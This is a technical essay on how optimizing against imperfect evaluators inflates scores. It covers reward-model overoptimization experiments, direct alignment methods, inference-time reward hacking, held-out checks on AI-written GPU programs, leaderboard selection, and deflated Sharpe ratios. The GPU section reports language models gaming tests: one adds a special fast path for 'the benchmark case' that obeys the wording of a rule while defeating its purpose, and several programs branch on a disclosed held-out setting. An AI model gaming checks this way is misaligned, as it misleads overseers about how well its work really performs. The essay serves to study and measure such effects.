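Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result worse than a chosen threshold between two reference points. The first is the best result expected from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random controls would fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. The second is the best result expected from an agent that competently pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect the second to be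 far worse, since such an agent might rearrange the world into something useless to people.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a similar scale. One end is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the other is a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If these are worth 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might lower the value to 99.9, while an agent that lowers it to 20 has undone four fifths of what people had.

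The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the minimum number of bits of information about the designer's wishes that a safe scoring rule must contain. This minimum is 1/a multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. Here, a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

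A simple case shows why the factors multiply. Suppose the possible outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest score in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, and information about one group doesn't help with another. For the agent's choice to be safe half the time, the rule must therefore give a safe outcome the highest score in about half of the groups.

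If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the theorem requires about 4 bits per group, or 4 million bits in total. That is half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount because they assume that each outcome for the software agent is the entire record of what happens, which might take terabytes to specify, and that a designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the first factor measures the information needed to find *some* safe outcome, not to describe a particular one in full, so it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

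The theorem also assumes that a designer who knows the value of one outcome learns nothing about the values of the others. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since a rule such as "do not disable the safety shutdowns" covers an immense number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the number of bits could remain enormous. But they still assume that the clusters are independent of one another, and leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. They also suggest that a designer who keeps updating the objective while the agent acts would need to specify less in advance.

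These results favour distrusting a very capable agent that fully optimizes a fixed objective. Another theorem in the same paper, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, favours a graded limit on optimization. It starts from the best policies that need no information and weights each in proportion to e^(λ × expected score), where λ is the strength of optimization. If the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they really do, then for any amount of information, however small, some scoring rule containing no more than that amount and some value of λ give a better average result than the starting point.

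We can see why from the weights. When λ is close to zero, true value changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between expected score and true value among the starting policies. If policies with higher scores tend to be better, a little optimization helps. As λ grows, more weight goes to the policies with the highest scores, where that tendency may no longer hold.

The theorem doesn't give the right λ, and a badly chosen scoring rule may not have one. In the earlier table, true value declines between 3.6 and 6.8 nats of optimization when errors are heavy-tailed, but is still rising at 10 nats when they are normal. To choose a safe limit, a developer would have to check the true value of outputs at several strengths of optimization.

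## Experiments with learned scorers

The results so far depend on how an evaluator's errors are distributed among highly rated outputs. Measuring that distribution requires knowing the true value of many such outputs. Collecting that many careful human judgments is expensive, so most experimenters treat a large model's ratings as the true values.

### A large model in place of the truth

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of answers that a language model had written to a broad range of instructions. The answer with the higher score always counted as better. The researchers then used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer would win. Each smaller model then served as the evaluator.

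They optimized answers against the evaluators by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the evaluator's score kept rising. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the paper includes the answers that scored highest with an evaluator of 12 million parameters.

| Candidates | Winning answer | Evaluator's score | Gold score |
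|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold scores fluctuate because they come from a single question; the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for what people want, since it rates the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge.

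### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. The average first draft scores zero. For best-of-n, they found

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the evaluator. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and β determines how quickly the gains turn into losses. β was smaller for larger evaluators, and it changed smoothly enough with size to allow predictions of the peak gold score for evaluators of different sizes.

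The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from its slope.

1. Multiplying out gives R = αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd.
2. The slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²).
3. Putting this d back into the formula gives a peak gold score of α²/(4β). One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.
4. The gold score returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

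For example, if the gold score peaks at the best of 64 drafts, where the KL divergence is 3.17 nats, selection has lost all its benefit at 12.7 nats, or about 890,000 drafts. For reinforcement learning, the same steps put the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, so the decline is slower. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small amounts of training.

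Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is much better evidence than a good fit to the original results, because researchers can often find a formula that fits data they already have. However, the new experiment raised the maximum d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, even though it used up to 60 times as many candidates.

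They had less success fitting the evaluator's own score. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit well, and their extrapolations to higher KL were consistently too low. A discount extrapolated this way would also be too low.

### Comparing methods by KL or by score

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and before the gold score began to fall. In best-of-n, KL divergence grows only as log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the last step produced, and KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. The two methods had therefore done very different amounts of optimizing at the same KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods.

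KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect quality. Suppose a base model uses British spelling in 1% of its texts, and training happens to raise that to 100%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. That is more than the divergence from picking the best of 64 drafts, even though training hasn't selected for anything an evaluator rewards.

The evaluator's score works better as a common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against evaluator's score, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were much more alike. Under the assumptions of the earlier proof, the number of candidates doesn't affect the discount once the score is known, which gives a reason to expect this similarity. But reinforcement learning still needed a higher evaluator's score at first to reach the same gold score, and its gold score later peaked higher. Discounts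 taken from a best-of-n experiment would therefore be too small for systems lightly trained with reinforcement learning.

A KL penalty during training can also mislead her. In these experiments, a penalty raised the evaluator's score at any given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. So two systems at 10 nats could need different discounts because only one developer used a penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

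Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a base policy of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger model's outputs were better before optimization and improved less with it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This gives some hope that a discount can carry over between systems, but they tried only these two sizes.

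### Training without a separate evaluator

Many developers now train on people's preferences without building a reward model. In these direct alignment methods, the policy itself serves as the reward model. The policy that maximizes reward minus w times the KL divergence multiplies each output's base probability by e^(reward/w) and rescales the results to add up to one. An output's reward therefore equals w times the logarithm of its density ratio, plus a constant, so developers can adjust the policy until the preferred answers in their data have higher density ratios than the rejected ones.

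In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of w for each method. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

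This share also rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, the share was often highest after a quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as that formula, so these data support a rise and fall but can't show which formula is right.

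The policy's size mattered much more than in the earlier experiments. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This is compatible with the earlier finding because enlarging the policy in a direct method also enlarges the evaluator, and larger evaluators also withstood optimization better in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

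An ordinary accuracy check may not predict the discount. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of answers and how good the resulting summaries were. They argue that the preference data leave too much undetermined. For example, there might be three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data might contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's training objective then requires only that A and B be equally likely. A policy that gives A and B each a probability of one half meets this requirement, but so does a policy that always gives C, which nobody has judged.

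### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that, as expected, evaluators trained on more preference data withstood more optimization. But their constants followed no clear rule as the data grew, and evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues derived a rule for the largest possible gain in true value.

The theoretical setup has a huge list of possible responses, whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The evaluator learns about the responses only from M pairwise comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the prompt.

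1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected true value is just the average.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the new prompt.
3. Even someone who knew the true values of all these responses could do no better than pick the best one. The highest of 2pM normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Allowing for prompts that none of them suits changes 2pM to 1 + 2pM.
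4. A policy at K nats also can't raise the average true value by more than σ√(2K), by the same argument that limited the average error in the section on worst cases.

The smaller of the two limits applies, so the gain is at most

σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also prove that choosing the comparisons well can bring the gain close to this limit. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. When M and K are large, the gain from following this ranking is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

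Once K reaches about log(pM), more optimization brings no further gain in true value. If p is 1%, then with 600 comparisons the limit on the gain stops rising at K = 2.6 nats, the KL divergence of choosing the best of about 34 drafts. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops rising at 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 drafts. The useful number of drafts therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, but 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit on the gain only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

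The theorem concerns the gain rather than the discount. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an evaluator that scores each response by its expected true value given the comparisons. These scores need no discount on average at any level of optimization, so true value levels off and never falls. Real reward models do worse because they can give high scores to responses unlike anything in their data.

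Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to compare answers to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site. They trained evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n with the highest average gold score.

For the smallest evaluator, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The difference between the first two is too small to settle which is right. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger evaluators. The fit remained good when added noise reversed a third of the labels.

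These results support only the part of the formula that depends on M. The experiments did not test whether the best KL divergence grows as log(pM), and nobody can measure p directly. The researchers also found each peak by looking at the gold scores, so the gains are what someone would get if they already knew when to stop.

### Where selection starts to hurt

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define the hacking threshold as the point where more selection begins to lower true value. They rank drafts by the evaluator's score and describe four ways true value can change from the lowest rank to the highest.

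| True value as the rank rises | True value as n grows | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Improves | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Improves, then gets worse | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Gets worse, then improves | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Gets worse | Immediate decline |

In the two middle rows, the turning point can come so early that even choosing between two drafts goes past it.

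The street example belongs in the second row. Of every hundred drafts, 79 are unconvincing, 20 are sound, and one is a blind-spot draft that ranks highest. The best of n drafts is sound with probability 0.99^n − 0.79^n. This probability rises from 20% for a single draft to a peak of 83% at the hacking threshold of 14 drafts, then falls to 53% for 64 drafts.

The list of four curves is complete only if true value changes direction at most once as the rank rises, though Khalaf and colleagues present it as complete for any true value with upper and lower limits. Suppose true value is 0 for drafts in the bottom half, 10 from there to the 95th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 10 above that. The winner's average true value is then 4.5 with one draft, 7.6 with four, 1.0 with 64 and 9.9 with 5,000. A developer who saw it fall between four and 64 drafts would be wrong to conclude that further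 selection could only do harm.

To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of drafts that have both true values and scores from the evaluator. They convert the scores to ranks and calculate the n at which the winner's average true value stops rising. The method needs true values only once, for calibration, and they suggest getting them from a model that is too expensive to use every time.

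They tested this on evaluators with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In the runs where true value rose and then fell, using the calibrated n kept the gain and avoided the loss. In other runs, the evaluator's scores disagreed with the gold model's so badly that the best choice was not to select at all, so some evaluators may have no safe amount of optimization.

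### Maths problems with known answers

Maths problems allow the same kind of experiment without a gold model, because a program can check the final answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 512 solutions to each problem and a reward model choose one. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks from outside mathematics, accuracy fell much further with the same number of candidates, from 17.3% to 1.7%.

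Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by lowering the scores of unfamiliar solutions.

1. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a solution, using ordinary solutions that the Llama model wrote for GSM8K training problems.
2. For each new candidate, they measure how far the prediction is from the reward model's actual representation. The error tends to be large when the candidate is unlike the ordinary solutions.
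3. They subtract a multiple of this error from the candidate's score and pick the candidate with the highest result.

They call this caution, a form of pessimism, which means assuming the worst where an estimate is unreliable. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with the best number of candidates, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
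|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K improved steadily with the penalty, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak, which is still a much smaller loss than before. On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar solution worked best without the reward model's score.

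The penalty discounts each output individually, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how many candidates there were. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct solution to another problem rose from 976th to first.

The wrong solution had also ignored the required answer format, which ordinary solutions usually follow. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing the right format, and a misleading solution in a familiar style would probably get only a small penalty. A predictor can also be too good. The full-size predictors had about half the prediction error of the lightweight ones but led to lower accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the full-size predictors' ability to predict unusual solutions as well.

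### Reading a discount off the curve

To estimate the discount for best-of-n, one can apply OpenAI's pooling method to many prompts and take the true values from a better judge. This gives the winners' average score and average true value, and therefore the discount, at every n up to the size of the pool.

The table shows this for an invented evaluator whose gold curve is d(1 − 0.25d) and whose own score rises as 1.2d. The unit is the standard deviation of true value among first drafts.

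| Drafts | d | Evaluator's score | True value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 2.14 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 | 3.13 |

True value peaks at about 147 drafts. At 64 drafts, the discount is already larger than the true value, but selection is still helping, and the winner is almost one standard deviation better than an average first draft.

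These discounts are averages over many prompts and winners, and the result for a single text can be far from the average, as the riddle shows. A reader who knows the winner's score can get a better estimate by looking up the average true value of drafts with that score.

The curve is valid only under the conditions in which it was measured. The tasks must be similar, because the same reward model lost 8 points of accuracy on one set of problems and 16 on another. The optimization method must also be the same, including any KL penalty. Beyond the amount of optimization the experiment covered, the reader has to extrapolate using a formula. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction gives some support for extrapolating the true value, but not the evaluator's score.

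The evaluator must stay the same too. Developers often collect fresh judgments during training and build a new reward model from them, which should reduce the discount. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances covered in each round add up to d. Splitting the training into k rounds then adds βd log k to the final gold score. They had not tested this and expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short.

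Finally, the selector must be trying only to raise the evaluator's score. In the section on random errors, with true values and errors both of variance 1, the top-scoring draft of 64 had an average score of 3.3 and an average true value of 1.66. Suppose a hostile selector knows the true values and picks the draft that maximizes 0.8 times the score minus 0.2 times the true value. The average score of its pick is only 1% lower, but the average true value is 15% lower, at 1.41. The difference in scores would be hard to notice, and a discount measured with an honest selector would be too small.

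## Tests, leaderboards and trading records checked against fresh data

The gold models in the previous section can also be wrong. For a computer program, a leaderboard entry or a trading strategy, a better check is often to run the selected winner on data that the search never had access to. The difference between the old and new results then directly estimates the discount, as long as nothing else changed.

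### Programs that recognize their tests

Gallego made this check on programs for graphics processors. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up 22 programs, ten for scientific computing and twelve for cryptography. In each round, a model saw the best version so far, with detailed speed measurements, and wrote a new one. The new version replaced the old one if it gave correct results and ran faster on the test settings, usually three problem sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final version on a held-out setting, such as a different size or a different kind of arithmetic.

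Of 65 runs, 53 ended in a win, meaning a program at least 5% faster than the original on the test settings. Of the winning programs, 37 were also at least 5% faster on the held-out setting. Of the 16 that failed to transfer, ten ran slower than the original, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong results. The failure rate is 30%, but with only 53 wins, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 44%.

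One failure came from a step in a type of cryptographic proof called sumcheck. The program multiplies matching entries from several tables and adds up the products. There were two tables in every test setting but three in the held-out setting, which also used different arithmetic.

1. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a fast routine that ran only when d was 2. Its explanation called this "the benchmark case".
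2. The test settings used only the fast routine. By the end of the search, the program was 8.14 times as fast as the original on those settings.
3. The slower general routine had no effect on the score, so the search had no reason to improve it.
4. The held-out setting used the general routine, and the program ran at 0.90 times its original speed.

The instructions prohibited building such values into the code. Opus 4.7's program complied with the wording, because it read d while running and only then checked whether the value was 2.

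Gallego repeated this run once, and the model found a different shortcut. Instead of a special routine for d = 2, the new winner had a faster multiplication for the type of arithmetic in the test settings and kept the original multiplication for the other type. The result was almost the same as before, with 5.3 times the original speed on the test settings and 0.89 times on the held-out one.

The 16 failures had several causes.

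| Cause | Failures | Example | Speed on test settings | Speed on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning that helped only the test settings | 9 | Sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| A mistake in code that the tests never ran | 2 | A slightly wrong constant | 36.5× | Wrong results |
| A method suited only to the test data | 3 | Data spread evenly in the tests, unevenly afterwards | 6.87× | 1.02× |
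| No room for improvement | 2 | Held-out setting already at the hardware's limit | 1.40× | 1.01× |

The last two failures aren't evidence against the programs, because even a real improvement could not have shown up in those cases. An AI auditor assigned the causes, and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI auditor that hadn't seen the first one's answers agreed on 15 of 21 cases, including a few from outside the table.

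The number of rounds was nearly the same for all the winners, so it would not have helped anyone tell good ones from bad. The size of the speedup was not a reliable sign either. The program with the 36.5-fold speedup gave wrong results, while another had a speedup of 17.3 on the test settings and 17.5 on the held-out one.

Reading the code was more informative. Gallego found that a simple text search for code that branches on the test settings' values would flag every program that did so openly. But it would miss one of the worst failures, a program with no such branch that was 2.10 times as fast on the test settings and 0.34 times as fast on the held-out one. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared routine in a way that worked well when the program used it three times, as in the tests, but badly when the program used it 15 times.

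### When the search knows what the check will be

The instructions for three of the tasks mistakenly revealed the held-out setting. In four of the 37 wins that transferred, the program had a special branch for that setting. Those programs ran fast there, but their results are weak evidence of how they would perform on other new settings.

To test the effect of the disclosure, Gallego reran the three tasks with each model, once with the original instructions and once without the mention of the held-out setting. With the original instructions, four of the nine programs had a branch for the held-out setting. All four branches disappeared when the instructions no longer mentioned it.

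Removing the disclosure didn't lower the overall success rate, however. Seven of nine programs passed the held-out check with it, and eight of nine passed without it. GPT-5.5's program for Kyber, an encryption standard, did slow from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times without the disclosure, but the other two models failed the same task with it and passed without it. With only one run of each kind, chance could explain much of this. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure caused the special branches, but not that it generally inflated the results.

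Secrecy also fails if a model can guess the held-out setting. In one of the runs without disclosure, GPT-5.5 prepared its program for several common sizes of a cryptographic code, including the held-out one. It tuned the program equally well for all of them, so its success on the held-out size was real. Gallego recommends choosing settings that are hard to guess, such as problem sizes that aren't powers of two.

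### Keeping the best of several noisy readings

When Gallego timed four programs repeatedly, the scores for three of them varied by less than 1%, so luck explains little of the failures. Luck matters much more when an AI system's score changes from run to run.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, studied this in a system that plans trips. A harness is the code, prompts and tools around a language model. In each round, a second language model proposed two changes to the harness, and the researchers kept the better one if it passed their acceptance rules. They scored every version from 0 to 1 on the same 48 tasks. An unchanged harness's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.023, so they averaged four runs, which halves the standard deviation to about 0.0115.

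They give a limit on how much luck can inflate the winning score. If someone keeps the best of K candidates, its score exceeds its true average by at most

s√(2 ln K)

on average, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. This is Russo and Zou's bound for errors with normal-like tails, with the mutual information at its largest possible value, ln K.

One line of experiments with the small open model Qwen3.5-4B tested 26 candidates. With K = 26, √(2 ln K) is 2.55. Picking the best candidate after a single run of each could inflate its score by up to 0.059 on average. With four runs each, the limit falls to 0.029. To get the same reduction by testing fewer candidates, the researchers would have had to test only two. Repeating measurements is therefore a much more practical way to reduce this type of error than shortening the search.

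Tian and colleagues measured the new harness again after accepting a change. The table compares the winning scores with the fresh ones for three rounds they cite from the 4B line and for all three accepted changes in a line with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model and round | Winning score | Fresh score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, round 8 | 0.316 | 0.282 | 0.034 |
| 4B, round 10 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.039 |
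| 4B, round 11 | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| 9B, round 1 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.003 |
| 9B, round 2 | 0.379 | 0.366 | 0.013 |
| 9B, round 3 | 0.374 | 0.390 | −0.016 |

If two candidates are equally good, the winner's excess should average about 0.0065. The three 4B figures are far above that, but Tian and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problem, and the fresh scores are also noisy. The excesses in the 9B line average zero.

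Overestimating a winner can also hold back progress. In an earlier 9B line, the researchers accepted one very lucky score as the standard for later candidates and then rejected eight changes in a row for falling short of it.

Measuring again on the same 48 tasks corrects for luck, but a harness might still be tuned to those tasks, so the researchers had set aside 72 others. For the 4B model, the final harness raised the score by 0.143 on the original tasks and 0.133 on the held-out ones. For the 9B model, the gains were 0.056 and 0.119. The 9B model's held-out gain is unusually large, perhaps partly because the researchers measured the final harness on those tasks two nights before the other scores, and scores could drift by up to 0.05 between nights. Even so, neither model's gain was much smaller on the held-out tasks than on the original ones.

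This search tried more candidates than Gallego's but overfitted much less. It used 48 tasks instead of three settings, and many accepted changes were general, such as advice on how to submit a finished plan. A program that does one thing for d = 2 and another for d = 3 can exploit its test much more easily.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants of a model on the site before publishing one. They identified 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own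 models on the site.

They simulated how much a company could gain by publishing only its best-scoring variant. The paper reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. The two reported gains therefore imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points. The estimated gain depends mostly on which standard deviation is assumed.

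LMArena made the same objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation doesn't separate variants that voters really prefer, which a leaderboard is supposed to identify, from variants that score well by luck, whose scores fresh votes will correct.

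Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site by submitting one model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two scores for the same model would differ by 12 points on average. So LMArena was right that a gap of 17 is within the expected noise.

But a company can benefit from differences that are only noise. With the same standard deviation, the higher score of two identical variants is 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 is 22 points too high. Four other models ranked between the two identical ones, even though those were only 17 points apart. In another test, two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much voters liked them.

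LMArena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 variants corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so reducing the 11 points to 5 takes about five times as many votes. Calculating the discount therefore requires both the number of variants and the number of votes each one received.

If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. If the site gives old and new votes equal weight, an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 6.6 after another 2,000. Using only the fresh votes would remove the excess on average.

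Fresh votes can't correct a preference that voters share, such as a liking for confident answers. Singh and colleagues looked for signs that models could become tuned to Chatbot Arena in this way. When 70% of a model's training examples came from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge. The result is evidence that a model can become tuned to Arena-style questions, but it doesn't show how much human voters would overrate such a model.

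### Years of reuse with little overfitting

Researchers have selected image-recognition models against one test for much longer. For years they compared their models on the same 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar followed the original procedure to build a new test set. The models' accuracy on it was 11 to 14 percentage points lower.

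That drop does not appear to be a selection discount. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old images, newer models should have lost part of their advantage on the new ones. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the figure was 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably somewhat harder and that reuse of the old test had not caused the drop.

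*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, while the organizers used another part only once, for the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Calculations for ImageNet show why so many trials did little harm. If a model's true accuracy is 76%, its measured accuracy on a random test set of 50,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score about 0.6 points too high. The feedback-bits bound, which covers the worst possible use of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, allows an excess of 8 points, but the measured results show no sign of an effect that large.

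Even 0.6 points is probably too much, because the models aren't independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), by Horia Mania and colleagues, reports that ImageNet models tend to make the same mistakes. A test that happens to contain many easy images therefore raises all their scores and hardly affects which model wins. Two models with 76% accuracy and independent errors would differ on 36% of images, and luck would change the gap between their scores by 0.27 points. If they differed on only 10% of images, luck would change the gap by 0.14 points.

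The models also differ widely in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the shrinkage formula for random errors discounts a score 10 points above average by less than 0.02 points. The discount can therefore be tiny even after many trials, if the test is precise and the real differences are large.

### A discount for trading records

Investment analysts, by contrast, test strategies on past prices, where real differences between strategies are small, luck has a large effect, and a computer can try thousands of variations. The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction for the number of strategies tried.

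They first estimate how high the best ratio would be if N independent strategies were all worthless:

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ)·z(1 − 1/N) + γ·z(1 − 1/(eN))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies tried. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The bracketed term approximates the average of the highest of N standard normal draws. For N = 64 it gives 2.37, while the true average is 2.34.

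The deflated Sharpe ratio then compares the winner's ratio, SR, with this threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − skew·SR + (kurt − 1)·SR²/4)]

T is the number of returns in the record, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a normal probability. Skew is the skewness of the returns, which measures how lopsided they are, and kurt is their kurtosis, which measures how often they take extreme values. If big losses are more common than big gains, skew is negative and the result falls.

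In the paper's example, an analyst tries 100 strategies on five years of daily prices, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5. The variance V is 0.5 on an annual scale, skew is −3 and kurt is 10.

1. With 250 trading days a year, 2.5 becomes a daily ratio of 2.5/√250, or 0.158. The square root of V becomes √(0.5/250), or 0.0447.
2. For N = 100, the bracket is 2.53. The threshold is 0.0447 × 2.53 = 0.113 per day, or 1.79 per year.
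3. There are 1,250 returns, so the numerator is (0.158 − 0.113) × √1,249, or about 1.59.
4. The denominator is √(1 + 0.474 + 0.056), or 1.24. The quotient is 1.28, which gives a DSR of 90%.

This is below the usual 95% standard. If the analyst had ignored the search and compared the ratio with zero, the result would have been above 99.99%. The other rows show how the result changes with the number of strategies.

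| Independent strategies tried | Threshold (annual) | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 99% |
| 46 | 1.59 | 95% |
| 100 | 1.79 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 64% |

A DSR of 90% means that a strategy whose true ratio equals the threshold would have had a 90% chance of producing a worse record than this one. It is not the probability that the strategy is good. To estimate the true ratio, we need to know how much of the variance V is due to luck. Over five years, luck alone gives worthless strategies a variance of about 0.2. If the remaining 0.3 of V reflects real differences, true ratios average zero and everything is normally distributed, shrinkage gives an expected true ratio of 2.5 × 0.3/0.5, or 1.5. As before, that estimate doesn't depend on the number of strategies, whereas the DSR threshold does. The threshold is also calculated as if all of V were due to luck.

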